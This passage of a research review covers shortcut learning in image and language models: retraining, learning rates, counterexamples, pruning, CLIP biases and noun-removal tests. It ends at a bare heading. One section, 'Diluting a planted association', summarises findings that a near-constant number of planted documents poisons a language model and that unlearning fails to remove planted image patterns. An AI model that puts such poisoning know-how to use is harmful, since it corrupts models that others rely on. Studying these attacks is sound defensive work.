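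But these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer on Waterbirds to an ImageNet-pretrained network, its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the other layers on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of what a network learns from data with a spurious correlation.

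Better evidence comes from networks that started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and an object that was harder to classify in the bottom half as the core feature. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group, in line with the results of Shah and colleagues. The core feature was still decodable from their activations with high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When even 1% of the training images were counterexamples, the core feature was decodable in all three versions, almost as well as in networks trained without the spurious digit. Simplicity bias can thus keep a network from using a core feature that its activations contain.

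Retraining the last layer can't supply core features that the other layers failed to learn. On the hard staircase task, it raised accuracy only from 78% to 81%, compared with 88% for a network trained without the correlation. It also had a limited effect on reliance on texture. A standard ImageNet network, shown images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

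Last-layer retraining also requires data in which the correlation is broken, and collecting such data requires knowing about the spurious feature. When Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer on data with the original correlation, the spurious units in the parity task kept an average weight of 0.16, sixteen times their average after retraining on balanced data. The success of last-layer retraining is therefore not evidence that ordinary training would correct the weights.

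### Larger training steps

However, ordinary training settings can make a large difference. One is the *learning rate*, which determines how far gradient descent moves the parameters at each step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at many learning rates and found that higher rates generally led to less reliance on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable.

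In Colored MNIST, the core feature is a digit's shape and the spurious feature is its colour. In Double MNIST, the core feature is a dim digit and the spurious feature is a brighter digit beside it. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph of an object with a digit. Counterexamples make up 2.5% of the training data in the first two datasets and, for the network in the table, 10% in the third. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates, on test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. For CelebA, it gives worst-group accuracy.

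| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Small fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer, pretrained | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The researchers trained most of these networks until they classified every training example correctly, so the differences don't come from stopping some of them early. The learning rate mattered much more for ResNet50 than for the small network on the same data, so the effect of model size measured in the previous section may depend on the learning rate. Changing the learning rate had only a modest effect in the most realistic setting, where the pretrained network still misclassified more than half of the examples in the worst CelebA group.

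Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut by making its mistakes more confident. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut, so it gets majority examples right and counterexamples wrong. Large learning rates make its outputs grow quickly, which makes it more confident in both cases. The loss then almost vanishes on the majority examples but keeps growing on the counterexamples.

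For example, suppose 2.5% of the examples in a two-class task are counterexamples to a shortcut that contributes log-odds of k toward its label. The counterexamples account for 30% of the total loss at k = 2 and 95% at k = 5. They then dominate the gradient, as if they had been upweighted, and the resulting large updates disrupt the units that carry the shortcut. With small steps, these units can survive while the network memorizes the counterexamples.

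The researchers support this explanation by showing that networks in which counterexamples reached a larger share of the loss during training also did better on the balanced test data. This evidence is correlational, and they describe their account as far from complete. They also reject a conjecture by Puli and colleagues that high learning rates help by making the losses on majority and minority examples more equal, because in two datasets these losses were closer at low learning rates.

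Tuning other settings can produce similar gains in accuracy. On MNIST-CIFAR, the best result from tuning the learning rate was 47.5%, while tuning the batch size, the momentum or a penalty on the weights gave between 46% and 47%. The argument for the learning rate is that it more consistently combines this accuracy with other benefits, such as networks that still work after losing many of their units. The proposed mechanism also depends on training examples that contradict the spurious correlation. If the background matched the bird in every training photograph, the network would make no confident mistakes from relying on the background.

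### When the environment changes after training

A network that has only down-weighted a spurious feature can pass a test on clear images and still fail on blurred ones. In the log-odds model above, with λ = 0.9, the spurious feature's contribution settles at about 1.1, which doesn't change the decision when the core feature contributes 5. But if fog blurs a camera trap's pictures, the bird's body might contribute only 0.5. For a waterbird on land, the background then outweighs the bird, and the network gives the correct label a probability of only 35%. A test that varied the background but not the image quality would have missed this failure.

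A network with fixed weights can't correct this by itself. If its operators notice the failure and collect labelled photographs from the new environment, they can fix it with little compute by retraining the last layer, provided that the network learned the core feature well. But the background remains in the activations, so a later update on photographs with the old correlation could restore the shortcut without the network having to learn it again. Erasing the background from the activations would prevent this, but the network would lose evidence that helps it identify blurry birds wherever the old correlation still holds.

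## How many counterexamples does it take to remove a shortcut?

Training penalizes a shortcut only on counterexamples, so the effect of a larger dataset depends on how many counterexamples it adds. A dataset can grow by adding examples from the same source with the same share of counterexamples, by adding only majority examples, or by adding a new source in which the correlation is different.

If the data keep coming from the same source, the number of counterexamples is the size of the dataset times their share:

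| Training examples | 5% counterexamples | 0.1% counterexamples | 0% counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the last column, no amount of data can show whether the bird or the background predicts the label. Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules, one that predicts the label from the bird and one that predicts it from the background, and expects either rule to get 5% of labels wrong. When a waterbird on water is labelled "waterbird", the label is equally probable under both rules, so even ten million such photographs leave the odds between them unchanged. When a waterbird on land is labelled "waterbird", the label has a probability of 95% under the bird rule and 5% under the background rule, which favours the bird rule by 19 to 1. Three such photographs favour it by 6,859 to 1.

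A learner that must fit every example without memorizing exceptions needs only a few counterexamples to reject a shortcut, regardless of their share of the dataset. Neural networks usually need more because they can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Without counterexamples, the outcome depends on the network's inductive bias, which often favors the simpler feature.

Adding only majority examples can make a network rely more on a shortcut. For example, adding 9,000 majority photographs to a dataset of 1,000 that has 50 counterexamples lowers the share of counterexamples from 5% to 0.5%. By the formula 4λ(1 − λ) from the previous section, the gradient toward the core feature in a network that has learned the shortcut then falls from 19% to 2% of its usual size. A network that uses the shortcut still has 50 exceptions to memorize, but one that uses a core feature that is wrong 16%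 of the time now has 1,600 instead of 160. Discarding majority examples reverses both effects, which is why it helped large models in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

A new source can provide counterexamples much more efficiently. If the background is unrelated to the bird in 1,000 photographs from zoos, about 500 of them are counterexamples. If counterexamples make up 0.1% of the original source, it would take 500,000 photographs from that source to get as many. But the zoo photographs may introduce a new shortcut, for instance if only the waterbirds are behind glass.

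### Rare counterexamples in language data

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines two shortcuts based on shared words. In MultiNLI, the first sentence of a pair usually implies the second if it contains every word of the second. An exception is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", which doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists". Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are exceptions of this kind. In QQP, two questions with the same words usually have the same meaning, with 247 exceptions among 364,000 pairs.

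The researchers fine-tuned several language models on each dataset and tested them on HANS and PAWS, two test sets designed so that these shortcuts fail. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text.

| Model | Pretraining text | HANS (after MultiNLI) | PAWS (after QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
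| BERT large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped the models in the HANS column learn from counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, but it could not replace those counterexamples. Tu and colleagues removed MultiNLI pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Only 727 of the removed pairs had complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap may also have served as counterexamples.

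The improvement was also largest for the kind of exception that was most common in training. In about 85% of the 727 exceptions, the second sentence reuses words from the first in arbitrary order. BERT base scored 75.8% on HANS pairs of this kind, but only 52.7% on pairs like the one about the manager, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first.

Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, perhaps because its counterexamples are harder to learn. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on PAWS. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9 words. PAWS sentences average 21 words and have a more complex structure, and their meaning often depends on which two words have been swapped. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore be enough to remove one shortcut but not another.

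Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI and QQP examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on the two difficult test sets kept rising until around the tenth. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have missed most of this gain.

Data from other tasks also helped, seemingly by helping the model generalize from the few counterexamples in QQP. Training BERT base on QQP together with almost a million sentence pairs from other datasets raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP erased most of this gain, lowering the score to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs from QQP lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 exceptions from MultiNLI.

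### Starting with a balanced subset

The same counterexamples can have more effect if the network sees them at the right time. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a small network whose inputs contain a core feature of strength β_c, a spurious feature of strength β_s and noise. If α is the share of majority examples, the network learns the spurious feature first, and at that point has learned almost nothing about the core feature, whenever

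β_c³ < β_s³ (2α − 1).

At a majority share of 95%, this condition holds if the core feature has less than 97% of the spurious feature's strength. At 60%, it holds if the core feature has less than 58% of that strength. At 50%, it never holds, because the two halves of the data push the network's response to the spurious feature in opposite directions and cancel out. The condition doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data with the same share of counterexamples wouldn't change which feature the network learns first. But the theorem only describes the beginning of training. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks with unlimited new examples did learn the core feature later.

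Deng and colleagues therefore train a network in two stages. They first train it on a balanced subset, which for Waterbirds means 224 photographs, as in the discarding experiments described earlier. They then add the remaining examples in small batches, ten at a time for Waterbirds. They also use *momentum*, meaning each training step follows a running average of recent gradients, so the network keeps moving in the direction it took on the balanced data.

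In a simulation with 2% counterexamples, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A balanced start followed by all the remaining data at once gave 74%, and adding the data gradually gave 93%. The results on real datasets, again for the worst group, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | After the balanced subset | After adding more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
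| CelebA | 45.0% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.2% | 67.7% | 71.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the balanced subset, but the additional data also help, even though they come mainly from the larger groups. Majority examples contain information about birds, which a network that already relies on the bird can apparently use. But this reliance is fragile. When the researchers reset the momentum on Waterbirds after the first stage, the network soon started relying on the background and its worst-group accuracy fell.

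Like discarding majority examples, the method requires group labels for the training data. It also keeps whichever version of the network does best on the worst group in a validation set, and that version may not have seen all the majority examples. The results therefore don't show that the network would keep ignoring the background if training continued on the full dataset.

### Which examples teach the shortcut?

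Removing the examples that teach a shortcut is an alternative to adding counterexamples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that these can be a small minority of the examples that contain the spurious feature. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of everyday objects, and drew a line through the centre of 100 training images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). After training, they drew the same line through the test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

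The result depended on which 100 images they chose. When they chose the images that an ordinary network found hardest to learn, the new network misclassified nearly all the test images with the line. When they chose the easiest, it misclassified almost none. In the second case, the network did learn the line early in training but later stopped relying on it.

The gradient argument from the previous section may explain the difference. On an easy image, the model soon uses the object itself to give the correct label a probability of nearly 1, so the gradient that would strengthen its response to the line almost vanishes. On a hard image, the probability stays low for longer, and relying on the line raises it quickly.

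Mulchandani and Kim then trained a network to classify portraits by gender, with glasses as the spurious feature. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the portraits of men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing 97% of the portraits of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

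The training set contained no woman with glasses, so the network recovered without a single counterexample. It could do so because most of the men wore no glasses, and the network had to learn the face to classify them. The data did not determine whether glasses should override the face, and removing the hard portraits removed the main training pressure for them to do so. If every man had worn glasses and no woman had, the network would not have needed to learn the face.

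When the spurious signal is weak, as in this example, the method can remove the hardest examples in each class without anyone knowing what the spurious feature is. When the signal is strong, the hardest examples are mostly those without the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land, so the same procedure would delete the counterexamples. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the researchers used group labels and removed hard examples only from the groups with the spurious feature. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Anyone using the method without group labels has to know in advance whether the signal is weak.

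### Giving existing counterexamples more weight

If new counterexamples are unavailable, researchers can give the existing ones more weight. Serrano and colleagues did this for thousands of words at once, but the trained models remained biased. They measured imbalance as the average difference between a label's actual and intended share of the examples containing a given word. They then measured it for 200 random pairs of adjacent words, which they had not tried to balance.

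| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The imbalance for word pairs increased in all three datasets and doubled in SNLI. For MultiNLI, the procedure increased even the imbalance for single words, so the researchers left that dataset out.

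Smaller networks were also trained from scratch on the reweighted data, to rule out the pretraining text as the source of the remaining bias. They were clearly biased on all three datasets, and on QQP the statistical evidence of bias was stronger than for a network trained on the original data.

The word pairs may explain the remaining bias, but this is unproven because the researchers measured the pairs only in the data, not in the models' behaviour. The few examples with unusual labels may also be of poor quality. In SNLI, people wrote sentences about photographs, and a photograph rarely shows anyone's "favorite" thing, so examples with this word should usually be labelled "neither". Some of those with another label may be mistakes, and giving them more weight would then make the model learn the mistakes.

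Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to remove such biases. Their experiments support this only for reweighting, which, unlike collecting new counterexamples, adds no variety to the data.

### Image models trained on the web

Training on web data doesn't always remove a shortcut, even though a collection of billions of photographs includes many animals in unusual places. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images recognized 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% of those over land. The model had not trained on the Waterbirds dataset, so it probably learned the association from the web. A related model trained on 12 million images was less sensitive to the background.

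#### Data size

Wang and colleagues found that a larger pretraining dataset helped little in their tests on animal photographs. They suggest that a larger dataset may contain the same biases.

They also prove that a simplified CLIP model learns to match captions with backgrounds if the two are strongly correlated and the background takes up enough of the image. To test whether more detailed captions would help, they fine-tuned CLIP on images whose background colour usually matched the object, with captions that named both the object and the colour. The resulting models were no more robust than models from ordinary supervised training.

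*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that CLIP's accuracy on images of two concepts correlates strongly with how often the concepts appear together in its pretraining data, relative to how often they would by chance. This ratio doesn't change if a dataset doubles in size with the same mixture of images, so the finding indirectly supports the explanation that larger datasets keep the same biases.

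Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reach a more favourable conclusion about data size. They tested 194 public models, trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion images. In one test, UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The images have two spurious features, the background and a nearby object, and both can suggest the wrong answer. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations across all the models, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row gives the average change in 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size.

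| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Effect of a larger model alone (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The two studies may disagree about the effect of dataset size because Sarridis and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes. The larger datasets may also differ from the smaller ones in quality or in the variety of their sources, so the correlation of 0.41 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

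#### Data quality

Both studies found that models trained on carefully filtered data did better. On UrbanCars, models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. The two averages come from different models, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering. Models trained on filtered and larger datasets still tended to do better when model family, image resolution and patch size were held fixed.

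In the animal photographs, training on filtered data reduced the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but the error rate there was still about twice as high as on the usual ones. The remaining drop may have little to do with backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues found that for two models trained on filtered data, the drops of about 10 and 6 points barely changed when they removed the background. Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale. Filtering may therefore have reduced reliance on the background more than the error rates suggest.

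#### Model size

The studies disagree most about model size. Larger CLIP models had a smaller drop on unusual backgrounds, but on UrbanCars size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy. The average loss of 4.2 points from using a larger model predicts individual cases poorly, because accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13.

Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% scored 31.2% and 86.4% on the worst group in UrbanCars. A low score may not come entirely from shortcuts, since a model that often mistakes a jeep for a city car would also do badly on some group. The gap in accuracy between groups with the same kind of car would be better evidence of a shortcut.

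### Diluting a planted association

People can also put an association into training data on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of planted documents needed to teach a language model an association stayed nearly constant as the dataset and the model grew (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

More data from ordinary sources may therefore not weaken such an association, even though the planted documents become a smaller share of the total. This may be because, as in the two-rule calculation, a document without the planted cue is equally probable whether or not the model responds to the cue, so it isn't evidence against the association. A counterexample has to contain the cue and have a different outcome, and a larger dataset from ordinary sources may include none if the cue is rare enough.

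Image networks behave similarly. Yang and colleagues planted patterns in a few training images, then tried to remove the patterns' influence with methods meant to make a trained network forget particular examples. One of these methods continues training on only the images without planted patterns. On all three datasets, the networks responded to the patterns about as strongly as before.

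## Do larger language models drop the shortcuts they learn from text?

Language models also learn associations that nobody planted. People with surnames ending in "-kov" are more likely than others to come from Russia, so a surname helps predict a birthplace even in error-free text. Because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word, even an ideal predictor would use the surname. A larger model has reason to rely on the surname less only if it has better evidence, such as a memory of the person.

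### A surname that predicts a birthplace

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this by generating profiles of 20,000 invented people. Each profile has a full name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. A probability ρ sets how strongly attributes are associated with surnames. With probability ρ, a person's attribute is the one assigned to their surname. Otherwise, it is chosen at random from all possible values.

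The researchers first trained each model on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions per person. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about 5,000 of the same people. They also included questions about people who had not appeared in the texts, and the correct answer to these was "I don't know". This method, called *refusal fine-tuning*, is meant to stop models from making up facts. The names of known and unknown people came from the same distribution, so the questions to refuse could not be identified by name alone.

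The models were then given two tests, each on 5,000 people. One measured how often a model answered correctly about people it had read about, and the other measured how often it refused to answer about people it had not read about. The models in this comparison had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and both rates fell as ρ rose, even in the larger ones.

This range of sizes is narrow, and the task may have been too small for model size to matter. The training texts contained 60,000 facts (six for each of 10,000 people), so even the smallest model had more than 1,600 parameters per fact. A lack of capacity probably didn't cause the decline, which would explain why adding capacity didn't help.

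### Is the guess a mistake?

The two rates measure different faults. For an unknown person, the surname may be the best evidence available. With 100 possible birth cities, for example, the city assigned to the surname is right with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/100.

| ρ | Probability that the surname's city is right for a new person | Exceptions among the 10,000 known people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9,900 |
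| 0.5 | 50.5% | 4,950 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 990 |

At ρ = 0.9, a model that names the surname's city would be correct for about nine in ten new people from the same population. The test still counts these answers as failures because it accepts only "I don't know". The guess is reasonable, but the model states it just as it would a fact it has read, so the user can't tell whether it is a guess or a fact. The confidence would also be unwarranted for someone from a different population, such as a child of Russian emigrants in Chicago.

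Wang and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods can detect these guesses. They asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 known people, then changed the middle names to create people who didn't exist and asked again. The detection methods used the model's confidence in its answer or patterns in its activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the profiles to SmolLM2's training. SmolLM2 is an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

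As ρ rises, guesses would become harder to detect by the model's confidence, even if that confidence were perfectly accurate. The model would be almost 100% sure of a fact it had read 50 times. In the example with 100 cities, it would be 1% sure of its guess about a stranger at ρ = 0 and 90% sure at ρ = 0.9. The gap would shrink from about 99 points to about 10, and small errors in the model's confidence could easily hide a gap of that size.

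The paper's theory has a similar implication. It divides inputs into regions where 99% of examples share a label and a region where labels are random, so a model can only memorize them. The researchers prove that, as the dataset grows, certain models that fit every training example become confident about new examples in the predictable regions. No fixed confidence threshold can then separate seen examples from unseen ones. The paper calls these confident predictions hallucinations, but about 99% of them would be correct on new data from the same source. The model is approaching the Bayes-optimal predictor, so more data from that source would make it more confident.

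The models could have learned the birthplaces of known people, because the training texts contained them. When the researchers examined a medium-sized model in detail, almost all of its lost accuracy on these people came from answering "I don't know". It gave hardly any wrong answers, so it rarely replaced people's real birthplaces with the ones their surnames suggest.

The surname therefore seems to have affected the model's ability to tell known people from unknown ones. This may be because at ρ = 0.9, the model can predict most attributes from the surname without learning who each person is. It would then have little to distinguish a known person from an unknown person with the same surname when fine-tuning requires it to answer questions about the first and refuse questions about the second.

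The researchers also tested a wording cue, using a fixed wording more often for questions about the professions of unknown people. As the association between this wording and unknown people became stronger, the models again answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people.

### Associations in Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues could not set ρ in real text, so they estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and took each model's most common answer out of ten. They then counted the articles that mention both the people, places and organizations in the question and those in the answer, and divided by the number of articles that mention at least one of the two.

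The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by co-occurrence. In the higher groups, the models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently across the ten attempts. In the two smaller open models, detection methods also became worse at identifying wrong answers as co-occurrence rose, and in the highest group most methods were barely better than chance.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model gave the Association for Computing Machinery. By the Wikipedia measure, the phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer (0.0785) as with the right one (0.0099). The researchers think the model had very likely been trained on the correct fact but fell back on the general association. If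 so, an association replaced a learned fact, which hardly ever happened in their detailed analysis of invented people.

Co-occurrence is an imperfect substitute for ρ because correct answers also tend to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question, and a high score may partly reflect how much has been written about a topic. The four models also differ in many ways besides size. The GPT-5 results show that a large commercial model makes confident errors of this kind, but they don't show whether a smaller version would make more.

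### Removing the nouns

Comparing two models trained on the same data gives better evidence about size. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) made such a comparison in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a study of language inference (the sentence-pair task of SNLI and MNLI). They removed all the nouns from both sentences of each pair and measured how much of each model's performance remained.

Suppose the first sentence is "The committee approved the budget" and the second is "The committee never approved the budget". Without nouns, they become "The approved the" and "The never approved the". The sentences no longer make sense, but "never" still suggests a contradiction.

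The researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retained:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_clean is accuracy on the original sentences, s_pert is accuracy after the change, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is one third when there are three labels. For example, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on the original sentences and 72.8% on the same sentences with the nouns removed. It retained 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

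Removing words can also push a model toward one answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer for 96% of MNLI pairs when the nouns were removed, compared with 63% of the original pairs. Its scores for the three answers may still contain information about the right one, even if one answer nearly always scores highest. The researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest. The resulting *centred accuracy* differs greatly from raw accuracy for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 49% of its MNLI performance by centred accuracy but only 22% by raw accuracy.

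They compared MNLI with ANLI, which has fewer simple cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

| System | Retained on MNLI without nouns | Retained on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
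| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw accuracy) | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first (raw accuracy) | 43% | 38% |

The two OLMo models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The larger one was better at the original task, scoring ten points higher on ANLI. On MNLI without nouns, their centred accuracy was almost equal, at about 71% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. Having more than four times as many parameters had little effect on how well a model could do from the remaining words.

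### Cues or memory?

Prior exposure to MNLI's sentence pairs during training doesn't explain why models retained more on MNLI. The researchers searched for the sentences in public training data closely related to OLMo's and found 72% of the first sentences in one part of ANLI, but only 21% of those in MNLI. Across 80 comparisons in the four open models they ran themselves, the models were on average no more robust on pairs whose first sentence the researchers had found than on the rest.

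Cues in the second sentence explain the results better. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got 54.3% of MNLI pairs right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on the pairs this classifier got right than on the others, and the 7B model lost 4.0 fewer. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", both models lost more on the pairs the classifier got right. The pattern was less clear in other models, and Mistral Large 3 didn't show it on MNLI.

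The researchers then built a test that could not have been in any model's training data. They took first sentences from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write second sentences in two styles. One style followed the instructions given to MNLI's writers, and the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. The researchers removed pairs with disagreements or other problems, which left 368: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 free of the known cues, and 52 that paired an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one.

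| Retained performance | MNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| All language models tested | 50–75% | 37–57% | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Without nouns, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs. The advantage was 19 points for the smaller OLMo model and 18 for the larger, so size again made little difference. With only nouns and verbs, the seven models tested this way all retained more on the cue-free pairs. The absolute figures are less certain, because most pairs had only one annotator and the cue-free sentences tended to be longer.

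A model can also answer correctly without much of the input because it learned the answer in training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions when the passages were removed. The questions contained few useful cues, so the researchers attribute this mostly to biomedical knowledge. The larger OLMo model retained 77% and the smaller one 64%. A larger model may therefore do better on damaged inputs because it has learned more facts, not because it relies more on shortcuts.

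### When the cue misleads

If a model answers correctly without the nouns, the remaining cues are sufficient for those examples. This doesn't show that the model would rely on those cues when given the whole sentence, or that it would fail if they pointed to the wrong answer. Even a perfect reader would use "never" if the nouns were missing. All eight language models were right on at least 93% of the original cue-free pairs, so they can infer the answer without the known cues. Testing whether they rely more on the cues or on the meaning of the sentences requires examples where the two point to different answers.

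*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI rely on such shortcuts. The odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but that alone doesn't show that a model uses the word. The paper first measured how often a model still predicted the label a cue suggests on examples where that label is wrong. It then used a language model to rewrite sentences without the cue, keeping the relation between them the same, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

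BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not respond to cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. The two models are similar in size, so RoBERTa's much larger pretraining dataset more likely explains the difference. In a similar test on film reviews, the method did not find that the models relied on any of the cues, even though the cues were associated with the labels in the data. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't always lead a model to learn a shortcut.

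A misleading cue can make a model fail on text from a new source. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of RoBERTa to detect fake news in Urdu. In the training corpus, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. On held-out articles from that corpus, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.93. In a second corpus, half of the 13,388 articles were real, and both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of these articles as fake, so it did no better than guessing.

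The two corpora also differ in topic, with more politics in the first and more sport and film in the second. But a model trained on the second corpus scored 0.77 on the first, so the two have enough in common for some transfer. Length is therefore a plausible main cause of the failure, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Models that process both images and text can also follow misleading cues. *Seeing What's Not There* (2025) reports that spurious visual cues made such models more than ten times as likely to report objects that weren't there. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this study compared images that naturally contained a cue with images that didn't, which measures a correlation and not the effect of the cue. Other differences between the images could contribute to the result.

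Language models also rely on shortcuts in more recent work. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) try to correct this without retraining in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Their methods use a second model to write versions of the input in which the shortcut feature has a different value, then average the first model's predictions over these versions. In a test for toxic comments, for instance, the second model could replace the name of one religious group with another.

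They prove that some weighted average of this kind gives the best possible prediction that ignores the shortcut. But the correct weights depend on the training distribution, and in general nobody can recover them from the trained model and unlabelled test data. In experiments, a procedure that chooses among several averages performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the correlation. The original models must therefore have contained much of the information needed to answer without the shortcut, as the image networks did before their last layer was retrained.

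### Where size helps

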